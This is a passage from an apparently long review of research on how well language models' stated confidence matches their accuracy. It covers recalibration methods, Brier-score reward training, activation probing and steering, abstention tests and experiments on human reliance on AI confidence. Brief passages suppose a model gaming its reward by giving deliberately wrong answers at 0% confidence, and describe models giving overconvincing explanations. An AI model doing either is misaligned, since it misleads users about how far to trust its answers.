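These findings are compatible, because Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with little or none, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. When Yoon and colleagues made their models reason for longer by adding "Wait," to the end of the chain of thought, calibration did not reliably improve either. *ConfidenceBench* shows a similar levelling off in GPT-5, whose Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Some reasoning helps, and more helps if it leads to the right answer. A model that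 never learned an obscure fact probably can't work it out by thinking longer, but it can become more confident in a guess.

The training behind reasoning models can also harm calibration. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a known answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on six datasets outside its training. It was right 53.9% of the time and its ECE was 0.46, which is what a model would get by claiming 100% on every question. Before this training, its ECE was 0.40. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward training on mathematics lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.34 to 0.32 in that subject but raised it from 0.47 to 0.52 elsewhere.

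Asking a model to review its finished reasoning can improve or worsen its calibration, depending on the model. Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws, then state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with a stated confidence of 90–95% nearly doubled.

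### Correcting the number from past cases

With a record of past answers, a user can correct a model's probabilities without changing the model. A common method is temperature scaling, which turns a probability p into log-odds, divides by a constant T and turns the result back into a probability:

corrected log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

The analyst chooses the T that fits past cases best. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%. For the GPT-5.6 Sol answers above, a T of about 2.6 would turn 98.5% into 83%, close to the model's actual accuracy, and 90% into 70%. Platt scaling is slightly more flexible because it multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also shift all the probabilities up or down.

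Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, applied temperature scaling and Platt scaling to the likelihoods that models gave their whole answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.277 to 0.118 for GPT-4o and from 0.241 to 0.057 for Mistral 7B, a small open model. But Platt scaling raised GPT-4o's ECE on trivia from 0.090 to 0.232. A correction fitted to one set of cases should therefore be tested on another before anyone relies on it.

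Like any relabelling, temperature scaling cannot improve discrimination. If a model says 98.5% every time, the corrected version says 83% every time.

### Asking more than once

Agreement between samples can distinguish answers even when the model states similar confidence in all of them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) adds a check that compares the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in rival answers. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might state 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990, though at most one of these claims can be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that merely showing the model a claim raises its confidence in it, especially on unfamiliar subjects.

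Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and produces several alternatives.
2. It states its confidence in each one separately, without seeing the others.
3. A small language program reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer.
4. If the weighted total exceeds 100%, the analyst divides the confidence in the original answer by that total.
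5. The analyst averages the result with the sample agreement.

Suppose a model gives 80% to "B is the better choice" and, asked separately, 60% to "A is the better choice". These add up to 140%, so dividing by the total lowers the confidence in B to 80/140, or 57%. If 14 of 20 runs (70%) recommended B, averaging 70% with 57% gives about 64%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with GPT-4.1 on 914 SimpleQA questions. They measured sample agreement across ten answers, while the combined method used five answers and five alternatives. To test stated probabilities alone, they had the model list its best guesses with a probability for each.

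| Method | ECE | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| Sample agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Alternatives and agreement, from text only | 0.161 | 0.605 |
| Alternatives and agreement, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 |

The method in the last row does best on both measures, but it needs token probabilities, which Mei and colleagues note are generally unavailable for the leading closed reasoning models. Among methods that use only the model's text, the combined method gives more accurate numbers than sample agreement but separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same trade-off. Someone deciding which answers to double-check would do better with sample agreement alone.

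Taking more samples does not replace the comparison with alternatives. With Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 made almost no difference.

### Scoring single claims

The sentence about supplier B gives its price, its delivery record and A's record. The manager can't tell from one probability for the whole recommendation which of these facts to look up. Abbasli and colleagues therefore split each response into short claims that can be checked one by one. They score each claim by how often it recurs in other responses to the same question, by a separate check of the claim, or by a weighted mixture of the two. They then use past cases to recalibrate the scores.

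For GPT-4o on trivia, the ECE fell to 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole answers. The method's probabilities were right on average but poor at picking out errors. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.623, compared with 0.765 for temperature scaling, and its Brier score was also worse (0.208 against 0.165). For the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, even the ECE was worse than with no correction (0.200 against 0.046 for Llama), although the paper's text claims an improvement for every model.

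The method failed badly on questions with false premises. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412 with claim scoring and 0.118 with temperature scaling. Abbasli and colleagues explain that GPT-4o produced fluent, confident statements of the misconceptions, and the claims then received high scores. If the manager asks why supplier A went bankrupt last year, when it didn't, a model may repeat the false premise in its answer and then give that claim a high score.

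However, some of the deterioration may be due to a change of signal. The trivia result for GPT-4o used only recurrence across responses, while the TruthfulQA result used only the separate check.

Abbasli and colleagues recommend looking beyond the model's own confidence by retrieving evidence or cross-examining the answer for contradictions. Cross-examination produced an error of 0.112 for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA but 0.997, nearly the worst possible, for Mistral 7B, so it isn't reliable for every model.

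### Training with a Brier term

Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead. After reasoning, their model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

A possible worry is that the model could learn to give answers that are sure to be wrong and state 0%, which would make its confidence perfect. To see why this doesn't pay, let p be the chance that an answer is right. The expected reward works out as

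p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model is rewarded for both honest confidence and good answers. The logarithmic score lacks this property because its penalty has no limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would get 0.

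Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the new reward, the ECE on that dataset was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under ordinary reward training, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% versus 63.0%). On the six other datasets, the ECE was 0.21 rather than 0.46. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 points between stated confidence and accuracy is still enough to put many decisions on the wrong side of a threshold.

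Wang and colleagues identify one reason the gains are limited. In this kind of training, a model learns only from outputs it produces, and they show that the adjustment to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already writes it. If it writes "30%" once in a thousand answers, it has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its confidence stayed bunched at a few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

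They therefore add a stage before the reward training. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the share is 40%, so right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. Across the 50 responses, the targets still average 40%. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model practises the whole scale. The added stage lowered the ECE after Brier-reward training from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects.

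Cacioli had the same problem with Gemma 3 4B. He trained it to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers were right, but kept only questions on which its most common answer was correct. Nearly all the training examples then had a confidence of 95%, and the model got worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. After he put the other questions back, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.554 to 0.774. That second attempt was not part of his registered plan and needs replication. The model also stated almost no confidence levels other than 5% and 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

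### Why good numbers on one task may be bad on another

A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated on a test where it gets 90% right, but has an expected calibration error of 0.4 on one where it gets 50% right. The four models in Mei and colleagues' study came close to this pattern. They were well calibrated on two older benchmarks that they had nearly mastered and poorly calibrated on three harder ones. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, whose confidence followed the difficulty of the questions more closely. A model may therefore be well calibrated on a test only because the test is easy.

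The selection of questions can mislead in the other direction. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to challenge frontier models. Even a model well calibrated on the questions people normally ask would look overconfident on such a set, because the selection favours questions it unexpectedly gets wrong. Hard benchmarks may therefore exaggerate the overconfidence that ordinary users encounter.

Corrections have the same limitation. A value of T fitted to trivia reflects how overconfident the model is about trivia. Training can also teach a model to use clues that exist only in its training data. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of their HotpotQA questions, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. This is useful, but it helps less with a mathematics problem, where all the necessary information is given and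 the risk is a mistake in the working.

Every study above scored answers that the researchers could check at once against a key, so the uncertainty was whether the model could recall or work out the answer. A forecast, such as whether timber will arrive by 1 March, also depends on events that haven't happened yet. A model could be well calibrated about facts and still overstate how predictable deliveries are, and testing it on exam questions wouldn't reveal the error.

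Past events are a poor test of a language model's stated probabilities, because the model may have seen the outcomes in its training data. A sound test is to record each probability before the event, score it afterwards, as weather services do, and compare the score with that of a simple forecast. Supplier B delivered 11 of its last 12 orders on time, so a simple forecast for the next order is 92%. The model's forecasts are worth using if, over many orders, they get a better Brier score than forecasts based on the supplier's record.

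## Does the stated probability reflect the model's own uncertainty and guide its choices?

A stated probability can be accurate on average without influencing the recommendation it accompanies. In "Choose supplier B. I am 80% confident", the model writes the number last, so the written number can't have influenced the choice. Both could still come from a single internal estimate of how good B is, in which case the manager could learn something about this recommendation from the number. Or the model could choose B by one process and produce the 80% by another.

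Researchers have looked for such an estimate inside models. They have also checked whether models' choices fit the probabilities they state.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers activations. A linear probe is a formula that predicts something from them, such as whether the model's answer is right:

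prediction = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on one set of questions. If the formula also works on new questions, the activations contain the information. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the prediction.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers alter the activations as the model runs and see whether its output changes. One method, steering, adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations, such as the average difference in activations between cases with high and low stated confidence. Another, patching, copies activations from one run into another.

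These methods require access to a model's internals. The studies below apply them only to open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they give no direct evidence about GPT-6 or Claude.

### When a model computes its confidence

When asked how sure it is, a model might work out an estimate on the spot or retrieve one it computed while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. After the model had answered trivia questions, the researchers showed it each question and answer again, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence.

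A model's activations at one token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. No request for a rating had yet appeared at the line break, so the model would have to compute any estimate at that point without being asked.

The researchers found that steering at the line break raised or lowered the later rating. Steering at the next token had no effect, and neither did steering just before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first token.

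The researchers then replaced the activations for the answer itself with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence rating fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original line-break activations in a single layer partly reversed the drop. In another experiment, they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell even though the question and answer were unchanged.

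Finally, the researchers blocked the model from using particular parts of the text when it wrote its rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant token. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information had already moved into the hundred or more tokens of instructions that followed.

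Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model computes its confidence while answering and stores it to report later. They consider this the main route but not the only one. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the chain of thought contained other copies of the information.

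The stored estimate contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. So a stated number can reflect something the model computed about its own answer. That estimate may still be wrong. Gemma's ratings had an area under the ROC curve of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the answer's average token probability.

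All of these ratings were about an answer the model had already given. A model may work differently when it produces a forecast, such as the chance that timber will arrive late.

### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026) found in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that a model's activations can contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and reported the most detailed results for the base version of Qwen, which was not trained to follow instructions.

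The researchers first had the model answer each question 50 times, without mentioning confidence, and trained a probe to predict from the model's activations how often it was right. The probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. The researchers then asked the model how confident it was of answering each question correctly, without having it answer, and trained a second probe to predict the stated number.

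Miao and Ungar compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a usable signal of its own accuracy but fails to express it.

The cosine alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information. For example, the axes on a chart of people's heights and weights are perpendicular, but taller people tend to be heavier.

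The result also depends on how the researchers define the directions. When they used the difference between average activations in high and low cases instead of a probe's weights, the cosine reached +0.26 for a model that only stated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and stated its confidence in the same reply, which means the direction for higher confidence pointed partly away from the direction for higher accuracy. The negative result is more worrying for someone who asks for a recommendation and a probability together, although it comes from a small base model.

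Steering confirmed that stated confidence can change independently of ability. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65%. Adding the confidence direction to its activations raised the average to 99%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 23%. In these runs the model only rated its chances of answering correctly, so its mathematical ability had not changed.

These findings don't contradict those of Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, because a model could compute a poor estimate of its own accuracy, store it and report it faithfully. But the two papers disagree about how good the estimate is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe a number largely detached from accuracy. Differences in method may explain much of this disagreement. Miao and Ungar used much smaller models, and when they asked for confidence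 without an answer, the model had no finished answer to evaluate. Running both sets of tests on the same model with the same prompt would show how much disagreement remains.

### Components that inflate the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

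For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the correct answer. In some cases, the model was much less confident in the correct answer than it had been in its own wrong one. The researchers used these cases to trace which of the model's components favoured high confidence numbers over low ones.

The effect was concentrated in a small part of each model. Qwen2.5-3B has 527,743 possible connections between components. Keeping only the 3,000 most important preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75–79%. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and at least eight of each model's top ten components recurred across question sets. A check on Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

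If the same components raise the number on every subject, part of an "85%" comes from a general tendency to give higher numbers rather than from a judgment about the case. This tendency could exist alongside the stored estimate that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found, for example by adding to it before the model writes the number, but neither paper tests this.

Suppressing the habit doesn't necessarily make the stated probability more informative. When Zhao, He and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B more strongly on one set of questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The probabilities were closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, but they differed less between right and wrong answers.

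### When the probability and the advice don't fit

The manager can find some inconsistencies without looking inside the model. Suppose she tells it that reserve stock costs $20,000 and that a late delivery without it would cost her $100,000. It replies, "There is a 30% chance that the timber will be late. I recommend not buying reserve stock."

Her threshold is 20%, so the advice contradicts the model's own number. The expected cost of such a mismatch is

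loss × |stated probability − threshold| = $100,000 × |0.30 − 0.20| = $10,000

The manager can't tell from the reply whether the probability or the advice is wrong. If such orders come late 10% of the time, the advice is good but the probability is too high, whereas if they come late 30% of the time, the probability is right but the advice is bad. Either way, the manager shouldn't treat the 30% as the reason for the recommendation.

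She can learn more by changing the price of the stock and asking again in a new conversation. A model that acts on a 30% chance should recommend buying at any price below $30,000. If it still advises against buying at $5,000, it is either acting as though the chance were below 5% or ignoring the costs.

### Do models abstain when a mistake costs more?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran this kind of test on ten models. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

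c − (1 − c) × λ

This is above zero if c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A model should therefore answer at any confidence above 50% when the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, above 91% when it is 10, and above 99% when it is 100. The researchers told the models the penalty but left them to work out the threshold.

The models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where their stated confidence implied that they should usually abstain. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

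The table gives results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The third column shows how often the model's choice to answer or abstain matched the choice its confidence implied. The last two columns give average points divided by 1 + λ, first when the model made its own choices and then when the researchers applied the threshold for it.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit it | Score, own choices | Score, threshold applied |
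|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the threshold raised the scores of all ten models, so the stated probabilities contained useful information that the models weren't using in their choices. But every score remained below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The stated probabilities were too high, and the threshold let through many wrong answers.

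Consistency between a model's choices and its stated confidence doesn't show that the confidence is accurate, because a model that always outputs 100% confidence and answers every question is perfectly consistent, however often it is wrong. Among the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most consistent choices (62%) but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.73. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode had the lowest ECE, 0.47, and the least consistent choices.

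Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal estimate. If a model states 67% but its internal estimate is higher, some of its choices could be less irrational than they appear.

### Do decisions use information that the number leaves out?

A model could also be inconsistent in a way that no single reply shows. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The researchers asked for a probability and a decision about the same patient in separate conversations, so neither answer could influence the other. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

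Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about each patient's risk, those 20 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 80. If the 20 have it more often, the model must be using information in its diagnoses that the stated probability leaves out.

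The researchers predicted each decision from the model's stated probability, then checked how much the predictions improved when they added whether the patient was actually ill. The predictions improved to some extent in all 16 combinations of model and task. For DeepSeek R1 on the fever task, the prediction error fell by 23%. For GPT-5 on heart disease, it fell by 16% with minimal reasoning but only 4% with high reasoning. In several other combinations, it fell by less than 1%.

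Patients' characteristics could explain some of this. A model might, for example, be more cautious with older patients for reasons other than their probability of disease. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with these characteristics included. The improvement was usually smaller but remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

A second test was whether higher stated probabilities went with more positive diagnoses. For choices between "yes" and "no", 15 of the 16 combinations showed no significant violations of this pattern. The other was Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, where half the comparisons went the wrong way. Several models followed the pattern less consistently in choices that involved deferring, but GPT-5 with high reasoning passed every comparison.

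The researchers also tested whether the stated probabilities changed when they told the model that a different scoring rule would apply. The probabilities from GPT-5 with high reasoning moved by about 6 or 7 percentage points, less than they varied when the researchers repeated the same question. Llama 4 Scout's moved by about 22 points. They can't be settled estimates of the patient's risk if they change that much with the scoring rule, which is irrelevant to that risk.

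A model's probabilities should also be consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of a storm, a 40% chance of late timber if there is a storm and a 10% chance if there isn't. Its overall probability of late timber should be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. In the medical version of this test, the language models were typically much less consistent than a conventional statistical model, and the models whose decisions best fitted their probabilities were not reliably more consistent than the others.

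Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models weren't fully rational by these standards, but that the departures were often mild. Stated probabilities could therefore help predict a model's decisions, if someone checks them for that model and task. Passing the tests wouldn't prove that the numbers are the model's real beliefs. For example, a model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first test.

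The tests also work without any assumption about how bad each kind of mistake is. A model could therefore pass them all even if it always treated a missed disease and a false alarm as equally serious, including when a doctor told it otherwise. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found this kind of failure.

### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models first had to answer every question, and were then given the same questions with an option to abstain.

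GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would skip. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. Question difficulty added little to the prediction.

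In these results, "confidence" means the token probability of the chosen answer after temperature scaling, the correction described in the previous section. The corrected probabilities were fairly accurate, with an ECE between 0.007 and 0.078 depending on the model.

The researchers also had each model rate how likely its answers were to be right, in words from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than the corrected token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, they helped predict which questions the model would skip, even after the researchers accounted for the token probabilities.

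To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma. It abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 7.0% with strong steering towards high confidence and 66.5% with strong steering towards low confidence. They estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence rather than in the model's rule for when to abstain.

This evidence is weaker if the steering changed the model's willingness to answer as well as its confidence in the answer. That is possible because the researchers found the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak. Steering along that direction would reduce abstention either way. Their estimate of two-thirds has the same problem, because their measure of confidence includes the probability of the "abstain"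 option.

### Why the abstention results differ

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues mainly asked which questions a model skips, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked whether it skips more when the penalty for mistakes increases. A model can skip the questions it is least sure about and still use the same threshold whether the penalty is 1 point or 100.

The instructions also differed. In the first study, the abstention option came with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In a later round, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage, so the models did not have to work out a threshold from a penalty. With these instructions, the models did abstain more often when the threshold was higher.

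Even so, the wording of the instructions mattered a lot. With the original instructions, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best at the highest threshold. They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time. Their results are therefore better evidence that confidence influences abstention in models that readily abstain than that models generally do so.

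Differences in format may also have contributed to the contrast. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues required a single digit with no reasoning, and abstaining was one of the numbered options. Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked the model for an answer in its own words and its confidence in that answer. The two studies also tested different models, so comparing them can't show how much of the contrast is due to format.

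Models that responded to an explicit threshold often didn't apply it correctly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered under any threshold below that, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. At the same confidence, DeepSeek abstained half the time at a threshold of 76%, which is much closer to the instruction, although its behaviour changed only gradually around that point. A manager who gives a model her 20% threshold and asks only for a decision can't assume that the model will use it, which is a further reason for her to ask for the probability and apply the threshold herself.

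## Do people decide better when they see the probability?

A stated probability is useful to the manager only if she reads it correctly and acts on it. In experiments, people follow an AI's advice more often when its confidence is high. It is much less certain that this improves their decisions.

### What counts as a better decision

Most of the evidence comes from experiments because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, records of real conversations show what users type next but rarely what they decide. The main measure is joint accuracy, the share of final answers that people get right once they have seen the AI's advice. Researchers compare it with the accuracy of the person alone and of the AI alone. If the pair does worse than the AI alone, the person would have been more accurate accepting every recommendation.

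Joint accuracy can rise simply because people trust the AI more, but higher trust is not a benefit in itself. Suppose the manager picks the better supplier 60% of the time on her own, and the AI does so 80% of the time. Anything that persuades her to accept every recommendation raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points, even if it is just an attractive logo. If the AI were right only 50% of the time, the same logo would lower her accuracy by 10 points.

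Researchers separately count how often people follow right advice and wrong advice, because people who follow both more often have become more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad.

People's confidence in their own decisions also matters, because someone who feels sure may not check the advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's advice was right, but the AI's certainty affected their confidence more than its correctness did.

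### Better-calibrated trust, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people profiled in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants then chose between their own prediction and that of a conventional machine-learning model. Half also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

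Participants who saw no confidence scores chose the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the scores chose it much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when it was below 60%. Their trust was better calibrated, but they and the model together were not significantly more accurate.

The likely reason is that participants had nothing better to use when the model was unsure. Suppose people accept the AI's answer when its confidence is high and use their own judgment when it is low. Compared with always accepting the AI's answer,

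gain in accuracy = share of low-confidence cases × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. They were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so the gain in this formula would be negative. Profiles that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people. When the model's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

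Zhang and colleagues also had some participants work with a model that ignored marital status. These participants knew they had this extra information, but it made no clear difference, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without it (83% rather than 84%).

The experiment had only 36 people in each half, so it could have missed a small improvement in accuracy. The result still shows that people can use confidence scores sensibly without deciding better.

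### How people judge an answer without a number

Chat users often see no probability and have to judge from the text how much to believe it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people do this. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o. They read each answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

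In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The models' token probabilities, which participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations didn't convey.

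Some of the overestimation may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better performance would expect higher accuracy. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the second experiment, another 179 participants saw answers in which the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more confidence. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only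 the answer and the statement of confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write overly convincing explanations. People tend to prefer detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may reward detail. A model that has already committed to an answer may also write whatever text best supports it.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings in which it did, such as ratings of "I am not sure" when the token probability was low. In these ratings, participants' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, and no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. People might respond more strongly to such wording once they learned it was reliable.

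Only participants with multiple-choice questions had to give their own answers, and these did not become more accurate even with matched wording. Participants had little specialist knowledge and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. As in the census experiment, knowing that the AI was probably wrong did not give people the right answer.

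### When the stated confidence is wrong

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, they were right about 65% of the time. The researchers scripted an AI adviser to be right 70% of the time and to give a percentage confidence for each photograph. Its confidence averaged 60% for one group of participants, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

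| AI's average confidence | AI's accuracy | How often participants adopted its advice | Increase in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in either direction therefore removed about 40% of the benefit. Participants followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more right advice when it was underconfident. Most participants did not notice the error, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

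An increase of 11.9 points would take people from about 65% to 77%, above the AI's 70%. This suggests that people and the AI made mistakes on different photographs, so combining their judgments could improve accuracy. But every group saw confidence scores, so the experiment can't show whether accurate scores are better than none.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people and told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. These participants also learned the right answers during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they lost trust in its answers rather than just adjusting its numbers, even though the answers were as accurate as before. Participants with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice but rejected more right advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly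 more than the 7.2 points without the warning. Correcting the numbers before people see them may therefore work better than a warning.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference between good and bad confidence information. The study gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a scripted AI that described its confidence as high, medium or low, and could then change their answers. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, compared with about 26% for people in a pilot study.

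On eight puzzles, which the researchers call calibrated, the AI had high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven others, which they call miscalibrated, it had low confidence when it was right and high confidence when it was wrong. It had medium confidence on the remaining five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles but only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

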